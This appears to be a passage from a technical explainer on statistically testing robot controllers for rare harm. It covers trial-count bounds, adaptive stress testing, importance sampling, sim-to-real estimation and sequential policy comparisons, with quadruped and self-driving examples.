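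The calculations also assume that the safety data resemble the robot's future work. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) makes the same point about PAC-Bayes bounds, whose value depends on how the data were collected. Majumdar and colleagues extended their method to new environments with a different distribution from the training ones. Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating when the situations a policy meets begin to change.

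Hoeffding's inequality needs independent episodes as well. Five thousand hand-overs to the same worker provide a lot of evidence about that worker but little about anyone else. Suppose the arm hurts this worker in 2 per cent of hand-overs and passes the test with an upper limit of 3.7 per cent. A new colleague then takes over a tenth of the hand-overs and reaches for the tools earlier than the first worker did, and 40 per cent of those hand-overs cause harm. The overall rate rises to 5.8 per cent, above the permitted 5 per cent. More recordings of the first worker would not have revealed this danger.

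## Testing in simulation and on the robot

A designer can test any controller, however it was produced, by running it and counting how often it does harm. This requires no model of the robot and no access to the weights, and a test on the physical robot also covers the sensors, motors and software that proofs usually leave out. If no trial causes harm, the results only put an upper limit on the rate of harm in conditions like those of the trials.

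### How many harmless trials are enough

Suppose a robot arm hurts the worker in a fraction p of hand-overs. If the hand-overs are independent, the chance that n in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n harmless hand-overs, a tester can rule out a rate of p or more if this chance is at most δ, the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

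n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives 299 harmless hand-overs for a limit of 1 per cent (rounded to 300 earlier) and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent. For small rates, n is roughly 3/p. Hoeffding's inequality would require almost 15,000 harmless trials for the 1 per cent limit.

Testing cannot practically verify limits on much rarer harm. Showing that injuries happen less than once in a million hours requires about 3 million hours of operation without one. That would take a single robot 342 years, or a thousand robots 125 days of continuous operation. One injury during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. Even a controller ten times safer than the limit would have about a one in four chance of injuring somebody in the first 3 million hours.

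Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The fleets that existed in 2016 would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far.

A simulator shortens the wait because it can run thousands of robots at once. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a four-legged robot on 8,192 simulated copies. At 50 commands a second, one training run covered about 3,300 hours of walking. Testing a single set of weights for three million hours would take about 900 times as much simulation, so testers often search for failures instead of waiting for them.

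### Searching for failures

The leaning robot with the weak motor falls from any lean beyond half a degree. If its starting lean is normally distributed around upright, with a standard deviation of 0.125 degrees, the robot falls in about one run in 15,800. There is then a 98 per cent chance that 299 random runs would all succeed.

A tester can find the fall much sooner by using an optimiser, which searches for the starting lean that gives the smallest safety margin. The margin here is one degree minus the largest lean in the run. A start at 0.2 degrees gives a margin of 0.8 degrees, and a start at 0.4 gives 0.6, so the optimiser tries larger leans and causes a fall within a few runs.

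*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) applies this idea to object shapes, making small changes to an object's shape until a robot's policy fails to handle it. The researchers tested the changed shapes on real robots with a grasping policy and an insertion policy, and found that failures also occurred there.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. The learning algorithm controls the disturbances, and its reward favours sequences that are both harmful and probable.

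Suppose the weak-motor robot gets a random knock at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. A single knock of 0.5 degrees would take it from upright to its limit. A knock of 0.3 degrees followed by one of 0.24 would do the same, and this pair is about 170 times as likely. A tester who tried only large single knocks would badly underestimate how often the robot falls.

Lee's method works without access to the controller's internals, so it suits neural networks. Lee used it to find likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning located likelier failures more efficiently than an older tree-search method. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search tends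 to return failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They built knowledge of driving into the search and found a more varied set of failures.

### From failures to a failure rate

A search shows how a controller can fail, but not how often. Importance sampling can supply the rate if the tester records how the search chose its tests. It uses the same kind of weights that a designer uses to judge a new policy by old recordings, except that the policy now stays the same and the situations change. Each tested situation s gets the weight

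P(s)/q(s)

where P(s) is its probability in ordinary use and q(s) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

For the leaning robot, the tester could draw starting leans with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees instead of 0.125. Almost a third of the runs then end in a fall, but the tester weights a fall from 0.6 degrees as only 0.00008 of a failure. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 1.6 million ordinary runs, but only about 1,750 weighted ones.

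A poor choice of q can make the estimate much too low. If the tester tried only leans around half a degree to the right, the test would almost never produce a fall to the left, and the estimate would usually be half the true rate. To avoid this, the method in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) learns several sampling rules and mixes them, so that the tests reach different kinds of failure.

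*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested an entire driving system, including its deep-learning perception, in this way on a simulated highway. Importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. The gain was 900-fold for the leaning robot, probably because its test varied only the starting lean, while many more things can vary on a highway.

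### A failure search on a four-legged robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combined search, weighting and retraining. One of the test systems was a simulated Unitree Go2 walking over difficult terrain. As its controller improved, random terrain triggered fewer and fewer of the remaining failures.

They first ran the controller and labelled the last moments before each failure. A small network learned from these labels to score how risky each of 10,000 candidate pieces of terrain would be in the robot's current situation. The scores rank the risks but are not probabilities. The search then chose terrain with probability

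q(s) = (1 − ε) · score(s)/(sum of all scores) + ε/10,000

The last term gives every piece of terrain some chance, however harmless it looks.

He and colleagues trained a specialist controller on data reweighted by P/q to bring it closer to ordinary conditions. The robot switches to the specialist when the predicted risk is high and otherwise keeps its original controller. They repeated the cycle six times for the Go2. Across this task and a simulated manipulation task, the combined systems reduced failure rates by 59 to 67 per cent. On benchmarks for vision-language-action models, the reduction was only 8 to 25 per cent.

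If the search chooses the terrain at every step, these weights multiply over the run, as they do in long hand-overs.

### When a search finds nothing

Ten thousand search runs without a failure can be weaker evidence of safety than ten thousand random ones, because the search may have concentrated on the wrong situations. Suppose ε is 0.1 in the formula above, and ordinary use picks every piece of terrain equally often. In the worst case, the scores steer the other 90 per cent of the choices away from every failure. If each run involves one choice, a controller that fails in 1 per cent of ordinary runs might then fail in only 0.1 per cent of search runs. The tester would then need 2,995 search runs without a failure, instead of 299 random ones, to show that the ordinary failure rate is below 1 per cent.

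An optimiser that never tries some situations cannot support any such limit, however long it runs. The failures it finds are still useful, because each one shows the designer something to fix.

### The gap between simulator and robot

A simulator's friction, contacts, sensors and images differ from the robot's. When Ovinnikov and colleagues doubled the simulated sensor noise, the failure rate of their best type of controller on mostly difficult terrain rose from 6.7 to 10.1 per cent. If testers guess the noise wrongly, the failure rate they measure in simulation will be wrong, even after millions of runs.

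Simulators are often better at ranking policies than at predicting how well each will do. *DREAM* (2026) compared three types of policy on two manipulation tasks, and the simulator ranked them in the same order as the robot. But success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on the robot in all but one case. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead reports slightly higher scores in the simulator.

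*RoboWorld* (2026) presents a simulator that learned from data instead of following equations written by engineers. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) used a learned simulator whose scores for six RoboArena policies had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real results. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one very weak policy can raise the correlation a lot and *AnyRank*'s figure leaves out the weakest policy.

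A correct ranking of controllers is not enough for safety. If every controller did half as much harm in the simulator as on the robot, the ranking would be correct but the simulated harm rates would all be too low. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends that simulators also reproduce how policies fail under different disturbances.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

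A tester can measure the simulator's error by running some tests in both places. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimates real performance as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The second average uses only the paired tests. If a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of a large number of simulated runs, but the robot's success rate in the paired tests is 8 percentage points lower than the simulator's, the estimate is 82 per cent.

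They evaluated a policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. They ran it on the robot with other objects, from five positions each. With 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real tests alone. Getting an interval as narrow as 0.16 without simulation would have taken over 25 per cent more real tests. For another policy, the simulator's scores were unrelated to the robot's at the three easiest positions, and the extra simulation gave no benefit.

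The method in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) needs no real runs if the tester states how far the simulator may be from reality. If the simulated rate of harm is below 0.1 per cent and the real rate may be up to half a percentage point higher, the method guarantees a real rate below 0.6 per cent. To show that harm happens less than once in a million runs, the tester would have to know the gap between simulation and reality to about the same precision, which is hardly easier than measuring the real rate of harm directly.

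Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, allow for any simulator, however poor. Their method places imaginary bets against each possible rate of harm μ. Each bet starts with a wealth of 1, and every real trial multiplies it by

1 + λ·(y − μ)

where y is 1 if the trial causes harm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake. If μ is the true rate, the wealth does not grow on average, and it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore discard any μ whose bet reaches 20. The simulators help only to choose the stakes before each trial, so a bad simulator widens the range of remaining rates without making it invalid.

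Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and real robots, including a G1 humanoid following joystick commands. With 30 trials or fewer, the method's intervals were about 32 per cent narrower than those of other methods.

The gain disappears when a tester wants to confirm that harm is rare. For a rate of 1 per cent, the largest possible stake multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 after each harmless trial, so the wealth first exceeds 20 after 299 harmless trials. No simulator can lower this number, because the guarantee must hold even if the simulator is useless.

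### Comparisons that stop early

Testers often need to know whether a new controller is better than the old one. If they check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the new one seems ahead, each check adds to the risk of error, as with repeated safety tests. A sequential test accounts for this added risk.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method for comparing two policies that spreads the permitted chance of error evenly over a maximum number of trials. Before testing begins, STEP calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each point. In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel with two versions of a network from the same training run. The versions succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials each, and STEP could tell them apart from the first 19 trials of each. In another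 experiment, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 per cent of trials, and 100 trials of each were not enough for a decision.

Scoring partial success can reduce the number of trials further. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, which uses bets like Chen and Weng's on the difference between two policies' scores. For five tasks with a budget of 500 hardware runs, STEP used 376 runs with only success or failure recorded, while N-SCORE used 286 with scores for completed parts of the task. On an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE reached a decision after 29 trials of each policy, while tests based on success or failure had not reached one after 50.

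*AnyRank* extends this approach to several policies. After settling one comparison, it transfers that comparison's share of the permitted error to the others. This required up to half as many hardware trials as dividing the permitted error among all the comparisons from the start. A learned simulator can help decide which comparisons to settle first, but even one with a correlation of 0.89 only reduced the trials for a towel-folding task from 204 to 195.

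All three methods assume independent trials under the same conditions, and they save the most trials when policies differ clearly. Differences in rare harm are much harder to detect. An ordinary test needs about 18,500 runs of each controller to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000.

### What ANYbotics found on its robots

Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes four-legged robots, report that learned walking controllers with high average success can still have rare but serious failures, such as striking a lower leg against something. In their simulated tests, a run succeeded if the robot was still walking after 40 seconds and failed only if its torso touched something, so even repeated leg strikes did not count as failures.

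A separate network learned to predict future danger from the robot's tilt, legs folded too close to the body, and contacts with the thighs or lower legs. The training program then gave the robot more practice in conditions where the predicted danger was high, without changing its reward.

On the physical ANYmal D, this reduced lower-leg collisions by 63 per cent compared with a method that chose conditions by how fast the robot was learning. The reduction appeared in all three pairs of training runs. On the ANYmal X, which ANYbotics designed for places with a risk of explosion, the new stair-climbing controller had no such collisions in the hardware trials. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence unless there were many trials. Fifty climbs without a collision, for example, would show only that the collision rate is below 5.8 per cent.

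### Testing again after an update

Like a proof, a test result applies only to the weights tested. After an update, the count of harmless trials restarts from zero unless a certified region covers the new weights. A thousand robots need 125 days to complete 3 million hours, so they would never finish if each monthly update restarted the count.

Small changes in a training measure can accompany large changes in behaviour. Between the two versions of the towel-folding network, the average squared error in imitating new demonstrations fell only from 0.00161 to 0.00135, while the success rate rose by 36 percentage points. That update helped, but a harmful one could be just as hard to detect from such a measure.

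Retesting only the failures that prompted the update can miss new errors in ordinary cases. He and colleagues showed this in a small classification task. They trained one network on many different rare cases but few ordinary ones, and another on the reverse. On rare cases that the second network had never seen, the first was right 77.2 per cent of the time and the second 45.4 per cent. On ordinary cases, the first was right 70.8 per cent of the time and the second 92.4 per cent. A tester who checked only the rare cases would have approved the first network and missed its lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

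Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A tester can use it to look for situations that the old controller handled and the new one does not. As with other stress testing, finding none does not establish a failure rate.

Even with field data, it can be hard to tell whether an update has worked, as with Waymo's driverless taxis. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes a filing by the US road safety regulator about Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. The query is not a finding that the update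 failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The count alone is not enough to tell whether the update worked, because the rate of incidents also depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.
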